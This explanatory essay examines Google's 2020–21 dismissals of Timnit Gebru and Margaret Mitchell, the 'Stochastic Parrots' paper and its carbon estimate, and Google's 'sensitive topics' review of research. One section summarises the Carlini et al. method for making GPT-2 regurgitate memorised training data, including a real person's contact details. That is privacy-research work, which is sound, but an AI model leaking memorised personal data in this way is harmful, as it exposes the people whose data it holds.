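# Google's ouster of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and what it shows about corporate control of AI ethics research

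## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the dispute over its quality

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are computer scientists who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI). Google parted with Gebru in December 2020 and with Mitchell in February 2021. The conflict escalated over a paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Managers ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues published it in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Critics of the company often cite the episode as proof that technology firms control the ethics research they pay for.

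An employer can control research by changing how researchers word their findings, deciding whether the findings are published, or ending a researcher's job. A company may edit a paper heavily and still keep its author. "Stochastic Parrots" was published even though Google had ousted Gebru.

Both women came to AI ethics from engineering. Gebru earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images in words, moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and set up the Ethical AI team the next year. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. The Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of their work there. The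 team mostly published research, but it also changed products. It got Gmail's suggested replies to stop defaulting to "he" for engineers, and it devised "model cards", short statements of where a model works well and where it fails, which Google's cloud division adopted.

By late 2020 Google had a commercial interest in language models. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, in 2017. In October 2019 the company announced that its model BERT was helping its search engine interpret long queries. When a reporter asked whether the advertising team used BERT too, a search executive said they surely must. Google researchers were also building more powerful successors to BERT and to GPT-3, which the rival laboratory OpenAI had released in June 2020. This gave Google a motive to dislike a critical paper, but it does not show why managers acted.

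The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew of the draft by October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it, according to Simonite.

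### Who wrote it

The published version lists four authors. Bender and Gebru are joint first authors, and Gebru lists her affiliation as Black in AI, a network she had cofounded. The third author is Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and the fourth is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". This is a pseudonym for Mitchell, who still worked for Google when the final text came out in January 2021. The podcast TWIML later introduced her as a co-author under her real name.

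Bender and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that seven people wrote the paper and that an employer required some of them to remove their names. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* had counted six co-authors, four of them at Google, while Dean had written of Gebru, "four fellow Googlers" and some outsiders. Both counts fit a total of seven if the magazine left out Gebru. Bender (2021) identified Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as the missing co-authors in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lecture slides from that September. Five of the seven had therefore worked at Google, and three of those five do not appear on the paper.

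### What the authors argued

Bender and colleagues surveyed earlier studies, without running experiments, and asked what risks follow from making language models ever larger. Models had grown fast. BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

"Stochastic Parrots" begins with the computing, electricity and money needed to train large models. It compares an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide from one training procedure with the 5 tonnes an average person accounts for in a year. In one machine translation case, about $150,000 of computing improved the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.1. The paper then considers who is harmed and who benefits. People in the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan suffer from climate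 change, while developers build their largest models for English rather than Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The expense also shuts poorer laboratories out of the research.

The argument about training data is the longest. Text scraped from the whole internet might seem bound to represent everyone, and the authors go through the stages at which it stops doing so:

- **Access.** Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries.
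- **Selection.** The makers of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men.
- **Filtering.** The makers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably lost much that gay and transgender people had written for one another.

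A model trained on the remaining text absorbs its stereotypes. Testing the finished model catches only some of them, because automatic detectors of abusive language make mistakes and testers must know beforehand which groups to test for. "Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation where nobody recorded what went into a dataset and it is now too large for anyone to find out. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than the budget covers.

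"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" next warns of misdirected research effort. BERT and its successors had set records on tests meant to measure language understanding, and about a quarter of the papers the authors sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. Yet when other researchers removed accidental clues from some of these tests, the models' apparent understanding disappeared. The authors attributed this to the training data, which contain strings of words but not what the words refer to. On this view, higher scores do not necessarily bring researchers closer to machines that understand language, and pursuing them takes time away from other approaches.

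The last argument gave the paper its title. A language model, the authors write, joins sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Readers assume that someone meant something by a fluent text, so they supply the meaning themselves, which can lead to harm. Extremists could cheaply fill message boards with synthetic recruits. Fluent translations can hide errors. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Abusive or biased output can also end up in the training data of the next model.

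"Stochastic Parrots" advocated moving away from ever larger language models. It acknowledged that such models benefit some people, such as deaf people who use automatic captions, and asked whether developers could mark synthetic text so that others could detect it.

### Dean's objection

Dean told staff in December 2020 that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", in a message printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote, for example, that the authors had disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency when they discussed the environment, and had not taken account of recent research on reducing bias, but he named no studies.

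Google's reviewers read an autumn draft with 128 references. The published text has 158, and at least one critic who read both versions considers it much better. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and reported that it mentioned several efforts to shrink models, reduce the computing power they need and measure their bias, though the authors thought these efforts did not go far enough. "Ignored" was therefore too strong even for the draft. In the published version, Bender and colleagues discuss distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), tools for tracking energy use, and a workshop on efficient language processing. Dean's second example is better supported, because the authors write at length about measuring bias and choosing data with care but say little about methods of reducing bias in an existing model.

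Reviewers do not usually reject a paper over such gaps. Authors add the references, and Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was very open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote at the time that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. That is one person's experience, but it suggests Dean applied an unusual standard.

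### The 284-tonne estimate

The emissions figure can be checked more closely because Google researchers later recalculated it. Bender and colleagues took it from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), but wrongly wrote that Strubell's group had trained the model in question. The group had used published details to estimate the emissions from a "neural architecture search" at Google, in which a program trains thousands of candidate models to find a good design.

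The Google team had reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed a full-size Transformer running on eight Nvidia P100 chips, which would need 274,120 hours and draw about 1,515 watts. Multiplying power by hours, and then by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, gives 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the total is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included.

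In April 2021 Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Their co-authors included Dean and the people who had run the search. They traced most of the error to the size of the task. The Google team had searched with a small stand-in model and scaled up only the best designs. The smaller model cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of text cut it by a further factor of 8, for a combined factor of about 18.7. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of about 5.

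| Assumptions | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Full-size model, P100 chips, average US data centre | 284 |
| Small stand-in model, P100 chips, average US data centre | 15.2 |
| Small stand-in model, Google's chips, Google's Georgia data centre | 3.2 |

Emma Strubell replied in a thread that cites a 2022 article, so it was posted well after the dispute. Strubell accepted that Google's estimates were "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because they used proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres. That example is weak, because the carbon intensity of electricity in Georgia was within 2% of the American average. The largest error also came from misreading a public paper, although Patterson and colleagues admit that the necessary details were scattered across several of its subsections.

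Even so, Strubell has a better case than this suggests. The 2019 paper also lists the same search as taking 32,623 hours on one of Google's own chips, almost exactly the 32,633 hours that Google later gave. Strubell and colleagues left the emissions for that entry blank because they could find no public figure for the chip's power draw. With the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues measured, the otherwise unchanged 2019 method gives about 4.6 tonnes, so that one number from Google would have made the original estimate nearly right.

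This partly supports Dean's complaint, because the example was badly wrong and a reviewer with inside knowledge of the search could have spotted the error. But the authors could not have cited the correction, which came out about five months after Google's order and a month after the conference. The correction also did not resolve their concern, since Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 once had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly double the figure they had just refuted.

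Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, complained that later writers mistook the number, which estimates emissions from the search, for the emissions from training one model, which are about 1,300 times smaller. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), including Strubell, agree in *Misinformation by Omission* that "five cars" is misleading as a figure for AI training in general. They add that developers have reported higher emissions for recent language models, with 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3.

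### Outside readers

Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing, endorsed most of the paper's content in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), but thought it was wrong to target model size. Small models can also waste energy, repeat slurs and be hard to inspect, so a warning about size may persuade people that small models are safe. Later figures support him on energy. Switch Transformer, a Google model with 1.5 trillion parameters that uses only a fraction of them at a time, emitted 59 tonnes in training, about a ninth of GPT-3's total. But he went too far in claiming that none of the paper's concerns was about size. A larger dataset is harder to document, and the paper cites evidence that larger models reveal personal information from their training data more readily than small ones.

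Goldberg also objected to the paper's politics. He argued that "Stochastic Parrots" took for granted that a model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, when a model of language as people actually use it has legitimate uses. A model trained without slurs cannot recognise abuse, and a historian studying old texts wants their prejudices left in. Readers replied beneath his post that the paper only listed what could go wrong if someone released prejudiced output, and prescribed nothing. Goldberg added a note granting that others might read the passage this way, though he had not.

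The breadth of the paper's research counts in its favour. Bender said that no one person, or even two, could have covered so much literature. A long list of references does not prove that a survey is balanced, but the paper's acceptance after peer review is stronger evidence of its quality. Reviewers for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had no stake in Google's products and thought the work fit to publish. The authors presented it in March 2021.

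Many who read the draft did not understand why it was controversial. Mitchell had expected people to find it boring, and an academic who saw it after submission told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics* described the paper's subject as "well-understood problems". The paper's lack of novelty slightly helps both sides. A survey's value lies mostly in its coverage, so missing studies matter more in a survey than in an experiment. But a company also has less reason to block a paper that repeats what the field already knows.

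The paper's claim about meaning has held up least well. In 2026, AI systems built on language models produced proofs for major mathematical problems that had long been open, which nobody would expect from a device for stitching words together. A defender could answer that the 2021 definition did not cover models trained in other ways besides predicting text, as developers now train them. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, rejects the parrot claim outright but accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns. The arguments over data and environmental impact continue. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84% of language-model use on one widely used platform in May 2025 went through models whose makers had disclosed nothing about the models' environmental impact.

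How well the paper's claims have held up does not show whether Google reviewed it fairly. Nobody reading the draft in November 2020 knew what models would do six years later, and the objections Dean gave his staff were about efficiency and bias, not the claim about meaning.

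## How the paper was blocked and both team leaders lost their jobs

### From approval to exit

Gebru entered "Stochastic Parrots" into Google's standard internal review on 7 October 2020. Staff called the system PubApprove, and every paper by a Google employee had to pass through it before going to an outside conference. Approval came shortly after midnight, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side* (2020). Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, and a specialist in the subject had signed the paper off, and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it beforehand, VentureBeat reported. (VentureBeat dates the approval to September, probably by mistake, since the authors only began work that month.)

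Gebru had been open about the project. By Gebru's account, Google's public relations and policy staff knew of it before the writing started, and over the next two months they asked for updates but sent no comments. Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, heard about it and asked for a copy.

At about two in the afternoon on Thursday 19 November, Gebru received a calendar invitation for a meeting at half past four, with no stated subject. There, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research and Bengio's superior, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. The deadline was unrelated to the conference's timetable. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but not explaining why.

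Kacholia then gave Bengio a confidential document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. Simonite, relying on Gebru's memory and notes from the time, reports that the document contained no specific edits. The complaints were that the paper handled its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers the paper described.

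Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because the critics were still anonymous. In it she answered the objections and asked how the authors could revise the paper. She sent it on 27 November and told Kacholia she hoped for more conversation, not just more orders, as she recounted in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking only for confirmation that Gebru had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

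On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave the company, after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed the Ethical AI team. Platformer printed it in full. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, nothing came of them. She wrote that 39% of Bengio's hires that year were women, compared with about 14% across the organisation, and that leaders had no incentive to follow Bengio's example. She then described the order to withdraw the paper, called it a way of silencing marginalised voices, and suggested that her readers think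 about pressure from outside the company.

Kacholia sent her answer to Gebru's personal email address on the evening of 2 December. Google had already cut off Gebru's corporate account, and Gebru first heard the news when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Bengio said he was "stunned".

### Resignation or dismissal

Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned, citing the first of the two emails. Dean told staff that Gebru had set conditions and had written that she would otherwise "leave Google and work on an end date", and that the company had accepted her decision. Gebru agrees that she raised the subject of leaving, and tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday. The email had not been made public when DatacenterDynamics covered the dispute, so the public had to rely on each side's paraphrase.

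Gebru's claim that she was fired rests on Kacholia's reply. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, adding that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru tweeted that she had been fired for the mailing list message, but later clarified that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired. She told NPR Illinois that she had been "resignated", a verb her team invented for what had happened.

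The two sides largely agree on the facts. Gebru offered to leave on an agreed date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them, which under her terms meant she would leave, but it also refused to agree on a date and ended her employment immediately. Kacholia cited misconduct, which would have been unnecessary if Google were simply accepting a resignation. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what Google did on 2 December, although Gebru had offered to leave the day before.

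### The two-week rule

Dean also defended the order on procedural grounds. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper and that this one had arrived a day before its deadline. He did not deny that somebody at Google had approved it, writing that it "was approved for submission and submitted" before reviewers could respond.

Gebru's team answered on 7 December in a letter on the Medium account of Google Walkout, an employee protest group. They wrote that there was no hard two-week requirement. Using data on internal reviews, they calculated that nearly half of papers came in with a day's notice or less, that most approvals came just before the deadline, and that 41% came after it. The people who made these calculations worked for Gebru and were trying to rebut Dean. Vice and The Verge repeated the 41% figure from the letter, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

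The numbers, if they are right, show that Google seldom enforced the rule, but not how it treated a late paper once somebody objected. Still, a rule that managers waive for a large share of papers is a poor reason to block one.

Dean wrote that Google's review aimed to be as rigorous as that of academic journals, and a reviewer might well need two weeks for that. But Nicolas Le Roux remembered the review as a check for sensitive material, which a reviewer could probably finish in a day. If his experience was typical, Dean was holding Gebru to a timetable designed for a kind of review that researchers rarely went through.

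Lateness also does not explain Kacholia's order. She gave it six weeks after the approval, when the authors still had more than a month before their final version was due. According to the team's letter, Google gave them no written criticism and no chance to revise. A manager worried about a rushed review could have used that month to finish the review.

### Why Google blocked the paper

Kacholia gave the order 12 days before Gebru sent the two emails, so they can't have been the reason for it. Simonite found it unclear who decided to stop the paper, or why. In a message to staff, Dean called it a decision "that Megan and I ultimately made", which settles who decided, though not why. Who first complained to them is still unknown.

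Dean's official reason was the paper's quality. He repeated his objection to the section on energy use so often that colleagues joked about carving it on his tombstone. But the authors could have addressed it in revision, and Gebru had asked in writing what to change. The choice Kacholia offered is also odd if quality was the main worry, because removing the Google employees' names would have left every alleged fault in print and only stopped readers from associating the faults with Google. Dean could reply that Google's standards apply only to papers that carry its name, but that would mean the aim was to protect the company's reputation as much as the science.

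Commercial sensitivity explains that choice better. It also fits the confidential document, which Gebru remembers as defending Google's own products, because such a defence has little to do with gaps in a literature survey. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. On the other hand, Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the drawbacks of language models, and the paper discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Google's BERT. The commercial explanation is the most plausible one offered, but it remains an inference because no public document shows a manager citing lost revenue.

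Some people suspected a turf dispute. Google had several other teams working on what it called responsible AI, with closer ties to its product groups, and they may have felt that Gebru was encroaching. Two of those teams attended the September meeting on the future of language models, which Gebru's team did not attend. This suggests that rival teams had better access, but it is not evidence that any of them complained about the paper.

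Gebru's reputation inside the company probably affected how managers delivered the order. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers on AI often made managers nervous, but that authors could usually work through the objections. Public relations and policy staff had disputed particular wording in her team's earlier papers and, in her view, watered down the results. She expected the same again, but this time Google went straight to blocking publication. Google explained the secrecy by saying that, given her history, managers feared she would spread their criticisms around the company.

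### Why Google ended Gebru's employment

Writing the paper does not seem to be enough to explain Gebru's exit, because Mitchell co-wrote it and kept her job for another 11 weeks.

Dean cited Gebru's conditions as the reason for her departure, and Kacholia cited her message to the mailing list. Refusing the conditions would have led her to leave some weeks later, so on Google's account the second email made her departure immediate. Many employers would object to a manager telling hundreds of colleagues that the company's programmes were pointless and that they should look for outside pressure. But Dean exaggerated what she had said. He wrote that she had told staff to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), when she had told them to stop writing documents and concentrate on holding leaders accountable.

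Employees rejected this reason in an open letter that called the mailing-list message a "pretext", ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* reported. That goes further than the evidence, because the message did break with what companies expect of managers. But both emails were protests against the order to withdraw the paper. As far as anyone can show, Google dismissed Gebru for how she resisted its decision about the paper, not for the paper's contents.

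Gebru doubted that the paper alone explained the outcome, and a long history of conflict preceded it. Two months after she joined, Dean and a human resources representative called her in to discuss comments about "toxic men" and the shortage of senior women. She and a colleague later warned Dean that a male researcher had faced earlier accusations of sexual harassment. When the researcher's lawyers accused the two women of defamation, Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel. In the summer of 2020, she rebuked colleagues on a research mailing list for ignoring her warning about racist output from a new text generator. One Google researcher told Simonite that such arguments made people avoid her, but Gebru said the dispute had been productive.

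Gebru and Mitchell attributed Gebru's treatment to racism and sexism. Gebru was one of very few Black women in Google's research division. She told MIT Technology Review that when she applied to become a manager, Bengio had to relay a question from his superiors about whether she knew she could be fired. She learned that other new managers at her level had not been asked this. Her comparison is more informative than the one some critics drew with Andy Rubin, an executive who left with $90 million after an accusation of sexual misconduct, because Rubin's exit did not involve an ultimatum or a research paper. Without knowing how Google responded to a white or male researcher who made similar demands, outsiders cannot tell whether Gebru's treatment came from discrimination, dislike of an outspoken critic, or both.

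On the day Gebru left, the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organise protests (Fortune, 2020). The accusation concerned other employees, so it makes retaliation against Gebru somewhat more believable but is not evidence of it.

### Google's inquiry

A week after Gebru's exit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into it. He wrote to staff that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru objected on Twitter that he was sorry for how things had played out, not for what the company had done to her (tweets collected in CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert*, 2020).

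Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* reported that Google finished the inquiry on 19 February 2021 and did not release its findings. Dean instead announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, Google would more than double its staff working on retention, and progress on diversity would count in the performance reviews of vice presidents and above. He also promised clearer rules for publishing sensitive research.

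Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits after controversy*, a reprint of a CNN story. He apologized for how Google handled the exit but reversed neither decision. The new check on departures suggests that Google saw a fault in how it had parted with Gebru. But because the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the investigators asked why managers had stopped the paper. Gebru replied that Google was adopting some of what she had asked for without holding anyone accountable.

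### Mitchell's dismissal

Google fired Mitchell on the same day. She had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's exit, and in January she wrote a script to search her corporate Gmail account. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wanted to retrieve her own notes on incidents she considered discriminatory.

Google's security system locked Mitchell's account, and by 20 January the company had suspended her access. Google said an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts" (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*). ("Exfiltrate" means to copy data out of a protected network.) The Alphabet Workers Union, a new union for Google staff that included Mitchell, said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research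 group*).

Google dismissed Mitchell a month later, citing several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers responded in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

Both accounts can be true. A script that collects notes on discrimination may well pick up business documents and colleagues' personal details, and sending those outside would break the rules of most companies. The sharing is the more serious part of Google's charge, and Mitchell's searching her own mailbox does not explain it. But Google did not say what the files were or who controlled the external accounts. The accounts could have belonged to a journalist, to Mitchell's lawyer or to Mitchell herself, and these possibilities differ greatly in seriousness.

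Mitchell's case is weaker evidence of control over research than Gebru's, because neither Google nor Mitchell's lawyers gave the paper as the reason for her dismissal. The connection is indirect. Google blocked the paper and expelled Gebru for the way she protested, and Mitchell then searched for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI gave a similar reason when it announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication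 with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that the job included talking to METR. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't easily assess charges of this kind, because the company can say that the evidence is confidential. Companies need confidentiality rules, and some employees break them. But people who document mistreatment or work with outside evaluators handle sensitive material more often than most of their colleagues, so a manager who wants them gone can more easily catch them in a breach. To assess the charge against Mitchell, an outsider would need to know which files left the network, who received them, and how Google treated other employees who triggered the same alarm, but Google included none of this in its statements.

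## The "sensitive topics" review and the papers Google changed

Google intervened in other AI papers in 2020 besides "Stochastic Parrots". On 23 December, three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters revealed that the company had added a second check on research, the "sensitive topics" review, and had pressed researchers to avoid making its technology look bad in at least three papers. Insurance Journal also ran the full report, by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

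### How the review worked

Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June 2020. Google's standard internal review checked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. The new policy added a round of review for listed subjects, and Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on one.

The list had dozens of entries, including the analysis of faces and sentiment, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also covered China, Iran, Israel, religion, Covid-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data and self-driving vehicles. Two entries, systems that recommend or personalise web content and bias in Google's own services, were especially close to the company's main business.

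Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Much of the policy was reasonable. Universities also vet some studies before they start, and software that guesses people's politics warrants extra review. But public relations staff protect the company's image, and the policy gave them a say over studies of the company's own faults. Early consultation can also discourage work without leaving a record, since a researcher who expects a long argument with lawyers may choose another subject. Reuters reported no abandoned projects, so it is unclear whether this happened.

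Google's managers and lawyers were cautious about such work well before 2020, and that year's policy put their caution in writing and extended it. Simonite reports that Google held up its first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while managers debated whether to discuss discrimination in public. Mitchell's first publication at the company, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, went through several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

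The evidence for the policy itself is strong. Reuters quoted internal webpages, and eight current and former employees described the extra scrutiny. For the three papers, the reporters relied on one draft they saw, internal emails read to them, and unnamed sources. Google declined to comment.

Reuters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through the sensitive topics review. Its first approval came within about a day, which left little time to consult lawyers, but managers could have applied the policy in the six weeks before Kacholia's order.

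### The changes to the three papers

| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | The promotion of accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no mention of YouTube |
| Understanding a foreign language | A plainer statement that Google Translate was making mistakes | The authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, fixed inaccurate translations |
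| Extracting a model's training data | Leaked text might infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The leaks, without these legal risks |

The first paper is about the software that selects what people see on social media, video sites and online shops. Shortly before publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the "real challenges". One of the researchers later told the reviewers that the authors had removed every reference to Google products.

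A July 2021 version of *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affected readers. Its case studies describe how companies adjusted their recommender systems to reduce clickbait or promote healthier conversation. They name Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Yahoo, but not YouTube. The closest example to Google is an abuse detector made by Jigsaw, a Google unit, and the text doesn't mention who owns it. Readers learn a fair amount about Google's competitors and almost nothing about Google, which is a bigger loss than a change of tone.

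The 2021 text is less positive than the comparison in Insurance Journal suggests. The sentence about accurate information, fairness and diversity describes what earlier researchers wanted recommender systems to aim for, and it also lists reducing addiction and polarisation. The authors also criticise companies for tackling problems one at a time, often after they have spread. They may have revised the paper since 2020, so the 2021 text does not prove that the first published version was equally critical.

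Reuters could not find out why that first version credited no Google researchers. The 2021 version names two more authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, and according to a footnote, their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions. Google had apparently let a paper appear without its employees' names only months before Kacholia offered Gebru the same option for "Stochastic Parrots", so the option was not new.

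The evidence is weakest for the translation paper, because it comes from one unnamed source and Reuters did not identify the paper. The change also seems small, since an attentive reader could still work out that Google Translate had made errors.

### The lawyers' edits to the extraction paper

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), is a privacy study. It tested the common assumption that a model trained on a vast amount of text will not memorise particular passages. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate many samples, then picked out those that GPT-2 rated as far more likely than a comparison model did, a sign that GPT-2 had seen the text before. Of 1,800 such samples, more than 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data. One gave a real person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.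 Larger models leaked more training data than smaller ones.

Four of the twelve authors worked at Google, and clearing the paper took more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four, described the edits on 8 February 2021 in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Reuters saw the email and reported on it in a story that BusinessLIVE published as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*.

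Carlini wrote that company lawyers had required "negative-to-neutral" changes, such as replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". They also made the authors delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text. Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious" and likened them to "Big Brother stepping in".

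Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject and had edited the text thoroughly because legal terms were used inaccurately. This could explain some of the changes. "Breach" and "sensitive" have particular meanings in privacy law, and a company has good reason to stop its engineers from publishing amateur legal opinions that an opponent could quote in court. The changes to "concerns" and "dangers," which are ordinary words, and to the name of a Google product are harder to explain this way. So is the deletion about copyright. Whether copying a book infringes copyright is a question for lawyers, but the researchers could see for themselves that the model had copied it.

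Some of the softer wording did not last. Security Boulevard's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021) reproduced the abstract in January 2021, when the finding about larger models began with "For example". In the June 2021 version, it begins with "Worryingly", though Carlini's email had complained about lawyers objecting to "worrying". The June version also uses the word "sensitive" and names Gmail's autocomplete as a model trained on private messages. Google may have relented after the email, or the authors may have made the change without asking.

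The legal points reached the public too, because four co-authors outside Google published them on a blog run by AI researchers at Berkeley. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed GPT-3 reproducing about 240 words of a Harry Potter novel before its first mistake. The co-authors argued that memorising personal data probably fell short of the "appropriate security" that European law demands, and that people might be entitled to have their data removed from a model. They also noted that OpenAI had told the US Patent Office that well-constructed AI systems generally do not reproduce any significant part of a work they were trained on. Their results weakened that defence, which any company training such models might want to use.

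These worries were plausible. In *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*, Willison compares the Harry Potter page to evidence from the New York Times' later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that shows GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a model that memorises even a little personal data typically falls under data protection law.

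Google could therefore control the wording of papers its employees signed, but not what their co-authors wrote elsewhere. If all twelve authors had worked at Google, readers might have had to wait years for the legal argument.

### Critical work that Google published

Google publicized the extraction paper's main finding on its research blog. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) showed how a short prompt made GPT-2 print a stranger's contact details. By Carlini's account, the lawyers preferred the word "considerations" to "concerns", although the post itself uses both "concern" and "sensitive". The example embarrassed OpenAI more than Google, but the researchers chose GPT-2 because the model and its training data were already public, so the test put nobody's secrets at risk.

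Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* gives the same figure for "research papers and articles" on ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security. With so many publications, Google cannot have banned the subject outright. But the update mainly highlights research on methods for making models fairer or easier to interpret, and a company has less reason to object to such methods than to criticism. The total does not show how Google treated papers that criticised its products.

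The update also describes a review that restricted research for a good reason. A Google researcher working with the University of California, Berkeley had found five ways to fool a detector of deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos), and asked colleagues for advice because publishing the methods might help forgers. The reviewers approved the paper but decided not to release the model, a familiar compromise in security research.

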